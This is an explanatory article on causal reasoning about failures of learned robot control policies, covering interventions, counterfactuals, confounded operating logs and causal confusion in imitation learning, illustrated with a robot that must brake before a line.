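# Causal explanation of failures in learned control policies

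## What does it mean to explain a control policy's failure by its causes?

A learned control policy is a trained function, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot, vehicle or simulated agent observes into actions. Engineers use such policies to fly drones, steer cars and move robot arms. Some policies are trained by imitation learning, in which the network copies human demonstrations. Others are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Both kinds fail in use, such as when a car brakes too late or a robot arm drops a cup.

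*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), a study of policies that map camera images and a language instruction to robot motion, notes that a success rate tracks overall progress but reveals almost nothing about the causes of failure. To explain a failure causally is to name something that, had it been different, would have prevented the failure or made it less likely. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) finds that the two most influential statistical approaches to causation both rest on the idea of a cause as an intervention on a system. This idea helps engineers distinguish what they could change to prevent failures from what merely predicts them. For example, a warning lamp that lights up before most of a robot's crashes predicts them well, but removing the lamp would prevent none of them.

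### The control loop

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, describes a robot's work as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. Sensors collect raw data, software uses the data to estimate the robot's state and surroundings and decide what to do, and motors carry out the decision. The motion then changes what the sensors pick up next. On a real robot, these processes run at different speeds. In the textbook's quadrotor drone, the object detector handles about 30 camera frames a second, the map updates about twice a second, the planner runs about 10 times a second and the flight controller often runs around 200 times a second. A learned policy may replace one of these components or, in "end-to-end" designs, the whole path from sensor to action.

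Because each action affects what the policy observes next, an error usually spreads to later steps. A small steering mistake gives the car's camera an unusual view, and the next action responds to that view. By the time the car leaves the road, a long string of observations and actions looks abnormal, mostly as a consequence of the first mistake.

The standard notation keeps the parts separate. At each time step t the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and a reward r follows. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the environment's transition rule p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state. The sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run is a trajectory. As Gammelli and colleagues write it, the probability of a particular course of states and actions is a product:

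p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Retraining the policy changes only the π factors, while drying the floor or replacing a motor changes only the p factors. The formula assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next and that the policy has access to that state. But a robot has only its sensor readings, and much of the difficulty in explaining failures comes from what those readings leave out.

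In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns, besides a policy, to predict the next state from the history so far and a candidate action. Such a predictor is usually called a world model. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) lists planning, simulation and policy evaluation among its uses. To plan, the agent typically runs a number of candidate action sequences through the model, adds up the predicted reward for each, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and starts again from the next observation. Another survey, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), traces the idea from "forward models" in motor control research to Dyna, a reinforcement-learning architecture that joined learning, planning and acting through a learned model of actions' effects. PlaNet later learned its model from camera pixels and planned with it during operation, and Dreamer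 improved its behaviour on imagined trajectories.

World models are attractive for investigating failures because they predict the results of actions the agent never took, but those predictions may not have causal meaning. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) distinguishes a predictor, which specifies what is likely to come next, from a causal model, which specifies the mechanisms and therefore the effect of intervening on them. A causal world model both represents which variables affect which and predicts the results of interventions. The paper notes that Dreamer's learned states need not have an explicit causal interpretation, even if they work well for control.

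### A robot that must stop before a line

A small example makes the rest easier to state. A robot drives towards a line on the floor and must stop before it. The floor is wet half the time. In each run the robot brakes once, either softly or hard, and the run counts as a failure if the robot overruns the line. The chance of overrunning depends on the floor and the braking:

| | Soft braking | Hard braking |
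|---|---|---|
| Wet floor | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Dry floor | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose one run ends over the line. The cause may be in the environment, such as a wet floor. It may be a sensor that placed the line farther away than it was, so that the policy braked correctly for the wrong distance. Or it may be an actuator, such as a worn brake that delivers less force than commanded. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious fault of this last kind. Two robot arms can accept the same command to move the hand by a given distance and still behave differently, and a different gripper changes how the robot makes contact with an object. A policy that worked on one body can therefore fail on another without any change to the network.

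If the sensors and the brake worked properly, the suspected cause is the policy's choice to brake softly. In an agent that plans, that choice may have come from a world model that predicted a short stop instead of the long skid that followed, or from a planner that searched too few alternatives. The choice also depends on the training data, which may have contained hardly any wet floors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that even a shift in the environment too small to notice can take a policy outside the region where its training experience is dense enough to rely on. Because modern policies are opaque, operators have trouble telling when this has happened.

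These answers are compatible. Training data affect a run only through the policy they produce, so "the policy braked softly" and "the policy had seen too few wet floors" can both be true of the same overrun. The wet floor and the soft braking may also have caused the overrun together, and there are several competing formal accounts of which one then counts as the cause.

Rewatching a run does not always show even roughly where the fault lies. For *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, eight robotics experts watched video recordings and labeled each failed subgoal with an error type. The types include grasp failure, collision, navigation failure and semantic confusion, in which the robot mistakes one object for another. Several of these describe what went wrong but not why. A grasp failure, for example, could result from a misjudged position, a weak gripper or a badly chosen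 approach. Distinguishing these causes requires a claim about what would happen if one of them were different, and such claims need a more exact language.

### Causal models and interventions

That language is the structural causal model, a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it by four ingredients: the variables inside the model, the background variables that stand for outside factors, one function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The braking robot needs three equations:

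floor = f₁(U₁)

braking = f₂(floor, U₂)

overrun = f₃(floor, braking, U₃)

Under the first equation, the floor is wet in half of all runs. The second describes the policy, whose camera may or may not pick up the sheen of water. In the third, U₃ covers everything else that varies from run to run, such as dust or the robot's load, and produces the four chances in the table. In each equation, the right side determines the left, but not the reverse. Wiping the floor therefore changes the chance of an overrun, but pushing the robot over the line doesn't affect the floor.

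The notation do(a) means setting an action or variable to the value a from outside, rather than observing that it took that value. In the equations, do(braking = soft) replaces the second line with "braking = soft" and keeps the other two. Bareinboim and colleagues call the result a submodel. Everything upstream of the braking stays the same, so the floor is wet as often as before.

An experimenter can do the same thing physically by tossing a coin before each run and braking softly on heads and hard on tails, whatever the camera shows. Half of the soft runs then fall on a wet floor and half on a dry one, and the same holds for the hard runs:

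P(overrun | do(soft)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

P(overrun | do(hard)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

When braking is set at random, 40% of runs with soft braking end in an overrun, compared with 25% of runs with hard braking. The average effect of braking softly instead of hard is therefore 15 more overruns per hundred runs.

Runs of this sort supply interventional data, meaning data from an experimenter who sets a variable regardless of its usual causes. Most robots instead produce operating logs, which record trajectories in which the policy or a human driver chose the actions as usual. Such observational data can mislead when there is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both the action and the outcome. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment when they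 sense a severe underlying condition. Severe cases end badly under any treatment, so records that omit the severity can make a helpful treatment look harmful. The floor is a hidden confounder for the robot if the policy responds to it and the log omits it.

Whether a variable is hidden depends on the observer. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that agents differ in which variables they observe and which remain in the background. For example, one robot cannot determine where it is in a building, while another with better sensors has an almost perfect reading. For the braking robot, a moisture sensor beside the line would record the floor's condition, so an analyst could adjust for it and it would no longer be a hidden confounder.

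Two more conditions determine what we can learn from data. The first is support, also called positivity, which requires that every action being compared had a positive probability in the situation in question. If a policy brakes hard on every wet floor, its logs, however long, contain no soft stops on wet floors, so they provide no data for estimating the 0.6 in the table.

The second is identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. The coin-toss experiment shows how a lack of identifiability differs from imprecision. Suppose the experimenter records the braking and the overruns but not the state of the floor. The overall rate of 0.40 for soft braking is identifiable, and more runs would estimate it more precisely. The separate rates for wet and dry floors are not identifiable, because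 0.6 and 0.2 average to 0.40, as do 0.5 and 0.3, and no number of further runs would show which pair is correct. The experimenter could find out by also recording whether the floor was wet or dry.

Kori and Russo apply the same test to whole world models, asking whether two models that fit the same evidence can still disagree. They consider exact agreement too strict a requirement. Two models of a tabletop scene might store the red block and the blue block in opposite slots and still make identical predictions about every push. A model needs to be identifiable only in the respects that matter to the question being asked.

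### Three queries about the same action

With these definitions, "did soft braking cause the overrun?" splits into three questions that are often mistaken for one. They correspond to the levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Bareinboim and colleagues call the levels seeing, doing and imagining, and illustrate the upper two with a braking vehicle.

What usually follows soft braking? The answer is P(overrun | soft), the share of overruns among logged runs in which the robot happened to brake softly. Finding it requires only watching. What follows if someone sets the braking to soft? That is P(overrun | do(soft)), the 0.40 computed above, and it is the query behind a decision to change the policy. Both quantities average the failure chances in the table over the two kinds of floor. They differ only in the weights, as da Costa Cunha and colleagues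 show in general form:

P(overrun | soft) = Σ P(overrun | soft, floor) × P(floor | soft)

P(overrun | do(soft)) = Σ P(overrun | soft, floor) × P(floor)

Here Σ means the sum over wet and dry floors. The first line weights each floor condition by how common it was among the softly braked runs, and the second by how common it is overall. If the policy's braking is unrelated to the floor condition, the weights are the same in both lines, and so are the results.

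The same point applies to world models. A model trained on a log learns what usually follows an action. Kori and Russo give three conditions under which its prediction also holds for do(a), where the action is set from outside. No unrecorded variable may affect both the action and the outcome once the state is known. The action must have a nonzero probability in that state (support). Setting the action from outside must also have the same result as the same action arising in the normal course (consistency). If any of these conditions fails, they say, the output is only a prediction and can't be read as the effect of setting the action.

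The third query concerns one run that is already over. The robot braked softly and overran; would it have stopped in time had it braked hard? Answering this requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in the same run, with the same hidden conditions and noise, had something been different. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines the counterfactual Yₓ(u) as the value of the outcome Y in the submodel Mₓ when the background variables have the values u. Here, Mₓ is the submodel in which braking is hard, and u is the set of values the background variables had in the run.

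The 0.25 from the experiment applies to a fresh run on a floor as likely to be dry as wet, so it is the wrong answer for a run that ended in an overrun. The overrun is evidence that the floor was wet, because overruns are more common on wet floors, and hard braking also fails more often on wet floors. Learning that the floor was wet does not help much either, because the 0.4 in the table is the failure rate of hard braking over many wet runs, whereas the query is about a single run in which dust, load and everything else in U₃ had one particular combination of values.

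*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes interventional from counterfactual queries by time. Interventional queries typically concern outcomes that have yet to happen, while counterfactual queries concern events that have already occurred. Dawid and Musio draw a sharper conclusion from this contrast, arguing that studying the effects of an intervention requires no counterfactuals, while attributing a particular outcome to a particular cause does. When someone asks whether a known action caused a known outcome, only the relation between the two is uncertain. Relying on counterfactuals makes the answer somewhat arbitrary, and further structure in the problem can reduce this arbitrariness but in general cannot remove it. The coin-toss experiment thus answers the second query about the robot outright, but the third only with extra assumptions.

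### General and singular explanations

"Why does this robot tend to overrun?" and "Why did it overrun on Tuesday?" also call for different kinds of answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts the claim that drowsy driving causes crashes, which is about drowsy driving in general, with the claim that the drought caused the famine, which is about one drought and one famine. Philosophers call the first type causation and the second token causation. A cause of one particular event is also called an actual cause.

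Courts have had to distinguish general causation from specific causation. Dawid and Musio describe a 2014 case in which more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show first that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and then that it had done so in the individual cases (specific causation). The court found that general causation had not been established at daily doses of 10, 20 or 40 milligrams and left the question open for 80 milligrams. It also held that specific causation could not be established for the two women whose cases served as tests. Proving general causation would not have been enough to prove specific causation, because people also develop diabetes without taking the drug.

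The robot's failures have the same structure. The rates of 0.40 and 0.25 support the general explanation that this robot overruns as often as it does partly because it brakes softly. They don't establish whether soft braking caused Tuesday's overrun, since that run might have ended over the line under hard braking as well. Conversely, hard braking might lock the wheels on a particular run and cause an overrun that soft braking would have avoided, even though hard braking is better on average.

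Much published work on robot failures seeks general explanations. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) applied an automatic grouping method to the collisions of a camera-guided robot in simulated offices. The groups included thin protruding objects, uniform or featureless surfaces, and gaps that the robot misjudged. Several matched failure types that earlier researchers had identified by hand. These groups are useful for deciding what additional training data to collect. They are limited as causal evidence because the method used only runs that ended in collision, and featureless walls may be just as common in successful runs. They also don't show whether a glass door caused a particular collision or the robot was already moving too fast to stop.

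*Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) warns that whether an explanation is general or singular is a separate question from whether it looks forward or back. A technician who asks what will happen on the robot's next approach if it brakes softly is asking a singular question about the future. A fleet manager who asks why overruns doubled last winter is asking a general question about many past runs. Randomised trials under similar conditions may give the technician all the evidence needed. The fleet manager has to reconstruct what was different about last winter, and the investigator of Tuesday's overrun has to do the same for a single run that nobody can repeat.

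## Why can operating logs fail to show what caused a failure?

The fleet manager and the investigator of Tuesday's overrun will both start from the operating log, because it already exists and an experiment would cost money and might destroy a robot. Five problems can keep the log from showing what caused a failure, and even an unlimited number of runs would not solve them.

### Hidden confounding

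Suppose the braking robot carries a friction sensor, and its controller uses the reading to brake hard on 90% of wet floors and 10% of dry ones. The log keeps the braking and the result but omits the reading. With half the floors wet and the failure chances given earlier, 1,000 runs produce on average:

| | Hard braking | Soft braking |
|---|---|---|
| Wet floor | 450 runs, 180 overruns | 50 runs, 30 overruns |
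| Dry floor | 50 runs, 5 overruns | 450 runs, 90 overruns |
| Both together | 500 runs, 185 overruns | 500 runs, 120 overruns |

An analyst who has only the bottom row finds that 37% of hard stops and 24% of soft stops ended over the line. The coin-toss experiment gave 25% and 40%, so the log puts the two actions in the wrong order. Written as weighted averages over wet and dry floors, the logged rates are:

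P(overrun | hard) = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37

P(overrun | soft) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24

Hard braking looks dangerous in the log because the controller mostly uses it on dangerous floors. An engineer who made the robot always brake softly for that reason would raise the overall overrun rate from 30.5% to 40%. Always braking hard would lower it to 25%.

Logs of human operators can omit the cause of an action, because people notice things that no sensor records. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) describes drivers with a wider field of view than the car's camera. The drivers brake when they see someone waiting to cross, and the pedestrian enters the camera's view only afterwards, when walking in front of the car. A model trained on this footage might infer that braking makes pedestrians appear. A planner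 that uses the model to avoid collisions could then avoid braking altogether.

More logs of the same kind do not help identify the cause. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, study software agents made of linked components. They prove that even the best predictor of logged outcomes keeps a fixed error when someone sets the action from outside. In their linear model, this error grows with the square of the hidden variable's influence. It also carries over to later components, where it can grow, shrink or cancel out.

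### When the log does give the effect of an action

Logs are not always misleading, and the exception has a precise form. Let h be the recorded history up to the action a, and s′ the next state. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, which presents a world model for robot arms, give conditions under which

p(s′ | h, a) = p(s′ | h, do(a))

The equality mainly requires that h contain every variable the policy used to choose the action. It also requires support and consistency, as before, and an intervention that replaces only the policy's equation.

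The proof is short. Let z stand for every unrecorded condition that affects the next state, such as the water on the floor. Averaging over z, as over the two kinds of floor earlier, gives:

p(s′ | h, do(a)) = Σ p(s′ | h, z, a) × p(z | h)

p(s′ | h, a) = Σ p(s′ | h, z, a) × p(z | h, a)

The first factor is the same in both lines because the physics does not depend on who chose the action. The weights may differ. Setting the action from outside does not change conditions that were already in place and gives no information about them, so the first line uses p(z | h). In a log, the action may be a clue to z. Bayes' rule shows how strong a clue:

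p(z | h, a) = p(z | h) × π(a | h, z) / π(a | h)

If the policy chose its action using only h and randomness unrelated to z, then π(a | h, z) equals π(a | h). The fraction is then 1, so the weights are equal and the two predictions match. For the robot with the unrecorded friction sensor, the fraction for hard braking on a wet floor is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so the hard stops in the log include wet floors 1.8 times as often as they should.

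The condition is slightly stronger than necessary. An input can safely go unrecorded if it has no effect on the outcome other than through the action. For example, if a controller braked harder in even-numbered minutes, its log would still be usable without timestamps.

The proof also shows why partial observation alone is not confounding. If the controller had no friction sensor and chose its braking from a camera image that the log keeps, the water might still be just as invisible, but it could influence the braking only through the image, so the fraction would return to 1. The analyst still couldn't separate the failure rates for wet and dry floors, but could correctly estimate the average effect of braking for any given image. da Costa Cunha and colleagues make the same distinction between partial observation and hidden confounding.

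Gasse and colleagues use a door puzzle to show that a log can mislead when the person who produced it saw something the observer cannot. A light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. If a colour-blind person presses the buttons, the log gives the right success rates for anyone who cannot see the colour, 60% for A and 40% for B. If the person sees the colours and presses A on 90% of red lights and 40% of green ones, A opens the door 77% of the time it is pressed and B 80%. A colour-blind observer who copied the more successful button would choose B, even though A would work more often for them.

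An operating log may not show what caused a failure if it omits information the policy used. Engineers know which signals enter a learned policy's network, so in principle they can log all of them. But a policy with memory may act on something it saw ten seconds ago, and a log that keeps only the latest camera frame leaves that out.

If the log contains the floor's condition, the analyst can easily correct the comparison. One method, called adjustment, is to compute the failure rate for each kind of floor and average the rates, weighted by how common each kind is. Another, inverse probability weighting, divides each count by the probability that the controller would choose that action on that floor. Applied to the table, it gives the experimental rates of 180 / 0.9 + 5 / 0.1 = 250 overruns per 1,000 runs for hard braking and 30 / 0.1 + 90 / 0.9 = 400 for soft braking.

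A run usually contains many actions, so the correction must hold at every step. The sequential backdoor condition requires the recorded history at each action to block every non-causal path between that action and the outcome, meaning every path that begins with an arrow into the action. Bareinboim and colleagues show that this can hold even when hidden variables influence the actions. In their two-step example, one hidden variable affects both the second observation and the second action, but the second observation does not affect the result. Adjusting for the first observation is enough, and weighting recovers the correct expected reward of 0.9.

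Users of these methods cannot confirm from the log alone that the condition holds. Bareinboim and colleagues call the usual no-confounding assumption opaque and untestable in practice. When they apply weighting to a one-step problem that violates this assumption, they get an expected reward of 0 for an action whose true value is 0.4, and the error is not visible in the calculation.

### Actions the policy never took

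A log can satisfy the no-confounding condition and still not show what caused a failure. Suppose a controller always brakes hard on wet floors and softly on dry ones, and the log records the floor each time. No hidden variable influences the braking. The controller overruns on 40% of wet floors and 20% of dry ones, but an analyst can't tell how much of the difference is due to the floor and how much to the braking. If half the floors are wet, the failure rate for always braking hard is 0.5 × 0.4 plus half the unknown rate for hard braking on dry floors. That rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, and logging more runs of the same controller would not narrow the range.

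This is the lack of support defined earlier, and it affects any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. A neural network trained on such a log will still predict the outcome of soft braking on a wet floor, but only by extrapolation. As Bareinboim and colleagues note, some statistical methods deliberately fill such gaps by assuming a mathematical form for the relation between action and outcome. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how well the assumed form matches the real relation.

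Rare actions cause a milder version of the problem. If the controller braked softly on 1% of wet floors, 1,000 wet runs would contain about ten soft stops, and an estimate of the table's 0.6 from those stops would have a standard error of about 0.15. The problem is much worse for long sequences of actions. If a policy chooses between two actions at random ten times in a row, any particular sequence appears in about one run in a thousand.

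The remedy is to add some randomness to the policy while it collects data. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) mixes an expert's actions with random ones in a chosen proportion. In three simulated tasks where several agents must coordinate, a larger random share made it easier to recover which variables affected which. Ghosh also derives a limit on the model's error under new policies, which shrinks with the square root of the random share. Random actions do no harm in simulation, but a real robot would have to take some of the actions that engineers suspect of causing accidents.

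Confounding can remain even when some actions are random. If the braking robot chooses by coin toss on 20% of its runs and follows the unrecorded friction sensor on the rest, the logged failure rates become about 0.35 for hard braking and 0.27 for soft, so hard braking still wrongly appears worse. If the log marks the coin-toss runs, the analyst can use only those and recover the correct rates of 0.25 for hard braking and 0.40 for soft.

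### Controllers that hide what they correct

Analysts often begin by looking for variables that correlate with failure, but this search can be useless when a good controller compensates for the causes. Suppose the braking robot uses an emergency setting whenever the floor is wet, and this reduces its overrun rate there to 20%, the same as soft braking on dry floors. The log would then show the same failure rate for wet and dry floors, and for both brake settings. An analyst might conclude that neither the floor nor the brake setting matters. But if the friction sensor broke and the robot braked softly everywhere, it would overrun the line on 60% of its wet runs.

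Many algorithms that infer causal graphs from data rule out such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that two variables are uncorrelated only if the graph's structure requires it. The usual justification is that an exact cancellation between causal effects would be a very unlikely coincidence. Kennaway (2015) replies in *When causation does not imply correlation* that engineers build controllers specifically to cancel disturbances.

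Kennaway's simplest example has a controlled variable x, the controller's output o and an outside disturbance d. For a car's cruise control, x would be the speed, o the push from the engine and d the effect of hills and wind. The equations are:

x = o + d

rate of change of o = k × (target − x)

Kennaway simulated the system for 1,000 seconds with k = 100, a fixed target of zero and a slowly varying disturbance. The output and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, although neither directly affects the other. The controlled variable had a correlation of 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance. Both values are indistinguishable from zero in this simulation, even though the controlled variable has a direct causal link with each.

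This pattern follows from the equations. The controller holds x close to zero, so o must nearly equal −d. The small remaining movement of x is proportional to the rate of change of o. Kennaway proves that, under mild conditions, a bounded quantity has no correlation with its own rate of change in the long run. Recording a longer log or slightly changing k does not restore the missing correlations.

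Operating logs may not explain a failure that occurs when a controller reaches its limit. A car that held its speed on every hill for a year may suddenly slow down on one too steep for its engine, but the year of data contains almost no relation between slope and speed. The controller's output is more informative in this case, since it rose with every hill and would show how little power was left.

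Experiments can also expose the hidden links, though Kennaway points out that the evidence may look odd. If someone pushes on a variable and it does not move, something is probably resisting the push. The simulated controller kept deviations to about 1/23 the size of the disturbance. A learned policy that controls more loosely would leave more of the disturbance visible in the log.

### Records that keep only incidents

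Because storage is limited, companies may keep only the logs of failed runs. Without the successful runs, nobody can calculate how often each action leads to failure. Suppose the braking robot brakes hard on 90% of its runs, regardless of the floor. Per 1,000 runs, it has 225 overruns after hard braking and 40 after soft braking, so hard braking precedes 85% of its overruns. Hard braking is still safer, with a failure rate of 25% compared with 40% for soft braking. It precedes most of the logged overruns mainly because the robot brakes hard so often.

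Keeping only failures can also create correlations between independent causes. Suppose a worn brake and a faulty distance sensor each occur independently on 10% of runs, each is enough to cause an overrun, and nothing else causes one. Out of 1,000 runs, 190 fail: 90 with only the worn brake, 90 with only the faulty sensor and 10 with both. Among these failures, all 90 runs with a working sensor have a worn brake, compared with 10 of the 100 runs with a faulty sensor. An analyst could easily conclude that a faulty sensor prevents brake wear.

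The operator can easily fix this by keeping a random sample of uneventful runs, say one in a hundred, and counting each one a hundred times. This works if the chance of keeping a run depends only on recorded information. Human supervisors can unknowingly break that assumption by taking over just before a likely overrun, so that some of the most dangerous runs enter the log as successes.

### Several causal graphs for the same log

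Even with every run kept and every action tried, an analyst may not know which variables affect which. The log with the missing friction reading fits at least three causal graphs:

| Causal graph | P(overrun \| do(hard)) | P(overrun \| do(soft)) |
|---|---|---|
| Braking affects overruns, nothing hidden | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| The floor affects both braking and overruns, and braking affects overruns | 0.25 | 0.40 |
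| A hidden condition affects both, and braking has no effect | 0.305 | 0.305 |

All three produce exactly the same frequencies of braking and overruns. But the first implies that hard braking is harmful, the second that it is helpful, and the third that it is irrelevant, so we cannot determine the effect of braking from this log alone.

Choosing among the three graphs from the log therefore requires further assumptions. The order of events rules out an arrow from the overrun back to the braking, but none of the three graphs has one. Algorithms that search for graphs could use additional recorded variables to eliminate some candidates, but they usually require faithfulness, which a good controller may violate. Engineering knowledge from outside the log helps more here. The wiring diagram shows a friction sensor connected to the controller, which eliminates the first graph, and basic physics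 eliminates the third, since brakes slow robots down.

### Causal confusion: the same problem in training

A policy trained by imitation learns from a log of demonstrations, so it can make the same mistake as an analyst reading the log and act on something that merely correlates with the correct action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera records both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's behaviour very well but drives terribly. The same network trained with the dashboard masked attends to pedestrians and drives well.

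The paper tests the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs of simulated control tasks, for example as a small number in the corner of an Atari game. In Pong, networks that saw this number predicted held-out expert actions better but scored lower when they played. The paper also cites an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues in a near-photorealistic video game. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, so the difference in distance is the clearer result.

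Researchers disagree about whether this counts as confounding. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that it does not, because the learner in these experiments observes every relevant variable, so plain imitation would find the right policy given unlimited data covering all situations. They attribute the failures to feedback. When a car brakes by mistake, its next input includes that braking, so it brakes again and drifts into situations the expert never demonstrated. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the run's length. Gasse and colleagues also reject the confounding explanation for these experiments.

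The objection seems right for the brake light. In the demonstrations, the light and a reason to brake nearly always occur together, so the data contain few cases that distinguish "brake for pedestrians" from "brake when the light is on". This is a lack of support, and the car's own mistakes then take it into the situations missing from the data. Hidden confounding is a different problem, as *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also argues. It would arise if the driver had seen a hazard outside the camera's view. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) nevertheless puts both problems in one framework by treating the road hazard as hidden noise that triggers the braking and the light. The distinction affects the choice of remedy because more varied demonstrations can fix the brake-light problem, whereas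 Spencer and colleagues accept that an unobserved confounder would cause poor performance even with infinite data.

Several methods try to identify which inputs the expert used. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of the input factors. They then compare the resulting policies by running them, or by asking the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. With n factors there are 2ⁿ subsets, which is a serious problem for images. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds the search for causal inputs into a robot policy and reports better generalisation than the standard version. But its image encoder produces 153,600 numbers, so the method cannot examine every possible causal graph.

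Other methods use knowledge from outside the logs. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading input is the previous action, so its method can train without access to the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state of runs, which experimenters can usually choose. This helps their algorithm decide which inputs to mask. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm never masks an input that influenced the expert, and they tested it on two small simulated systems. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where human demonstrators looked, on the assumption that people look at what matters.

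Learners that practise in the environment have an advantage when the expert has information they can't see. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Swamy and colleagues that such learners can eventually match the expert if they use the history of the run, while purely offline methods come to rely on confounded features.

The same mistake can then reappear in the diagnosis. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, white backgrounds were associated with horizontal pulls. The trained robot often pulled horizontally when it saw white, which knocked the upper book down, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. One diagnostic method trained a classifier to tell failed states from successful ones, and its results appeared to implicate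 the stacked book. A second method, Cupid, identified the horizontal pulls against white as the demonstrations responsible for the failures. Rebalancing the training data accordingly raised success to 84%. That improvement is good evidence for the second diagnosis, because it came from changing the suspected cause. The first diagnosis was partly right, since nothing would have fallen without a stacked book, but retraining could not change whether books were stacked.

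### When nobody recorded the confounder

Adjustment needs the confounder in the log. If it is missing, analysts can sometimes use a proxy, a recorded variable that reflects the hidden one imperfectly. Let the braking robot's log include a humidity reading that matches the floor's true condition 80% of the time. Simply adjusting for the reading as if it were the floor does not work: the failure rates come out at 0.35 for hard braking and 0.27 for soft, still reversed. But an analyst who knows the 80% figure can do better. The log has 185 overruns after hard braking, and the humidity reading is "wet" for 145 of them. If x of the 185 really happened on wet floors, then

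0.8x + 0.2 × (185 − x) = 145

which gives x = 180, the correct number. Repeating this for the other groups of runs reconstructs the whole table. The method assumes that the reading's errors are unrelated to the braking and the result once the floor is known. If they aren't, the equation gives a wrong answer with no sign of trouble. da Costa Cunha and colleagues report 65% higher reward under confounding for a proxy-based method they developed, measured in their own test environments.

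When the error rates are unknown, some methods estimate the hidden variable along with the rest of the model. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one that fits a model with hidden variables to past data and then uses the model to learn a policy. The survey also covers instrumental variables, which influence the action but affect the outcome only through it. A firmware update that made half the fleet brake harder could serve as one if the choice of robots was unrelated to their floors and the update changed nothing else. Even then, the comparison gives the effect only for runs in which the update changed the braking, and extending it to all runs requires another assumption.

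Gasse and colleagues fit a single model with a hidden variable to a large confounded log and a small number of experiments. The environment follows the same equations in both datasets, and the hidden variable may affect the logged agent's choices but not the experimenter's. The log therefore restricts what the model can infer from the experiments. In the door puzzle, the log of the person who sees colours implies that pressing A opens the door between 54% and 84% of the time, and B between 24% and 94%. If a colour-blind experimenter then presses each button ten times and each works five times, the 50% for A is below the log's range and must be due to chance, so the estimate moves up to 54%.

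They tested the method with 512 logged samples on two toy problems, the door puzzle and a standard problem in which the agent must infer where a tiger is hiding. It needed fewer experiments than a model trained on experiments alone, or one that pooled the logged and experimental data as if there were no confounding. The guarantee requires the model's hidden variable to have at least as many values as the environment's true state. Learning such a model for camera images would be much harder.

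Without any experiments, an analyst can still calculate bounds. The reasoning is simple for a single action. Runs in which the robot did brake hard would have ended the same way had someone ordered it to. The other runs might all have stopped in time or all have overrun. This gives

P(hard and overrun) ≤ P(overrun | do(hard)) ≤ P(hard and overrun) + 1 − P(hard)

The braking log puts the failure rate between 0.185 and 0.685 for hard braking and between 0.12 and 0.62 for soft braking. Each range contains the true rate, but they overlap so much that they don't help in choosing between the two. With two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, such ranges always overlap, so a confounded log cannot establish which action is safer without further assumptions.

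The bounds narrow if we can assume a limit on how strong the confounding is. An engineer might know that the chance of hard braking stayed between 10% and 90% under all hidden conditions. In the weighting calculation, each logged stop, hard or soft, then counts as between 1/0.9 and 1/0.1 runs. The ranges shrink to 0.21 to 0.65 for hard braking and 0.13 to 0.58 for soft braking. The assumption is true of this robot, but the ranges still overlap.

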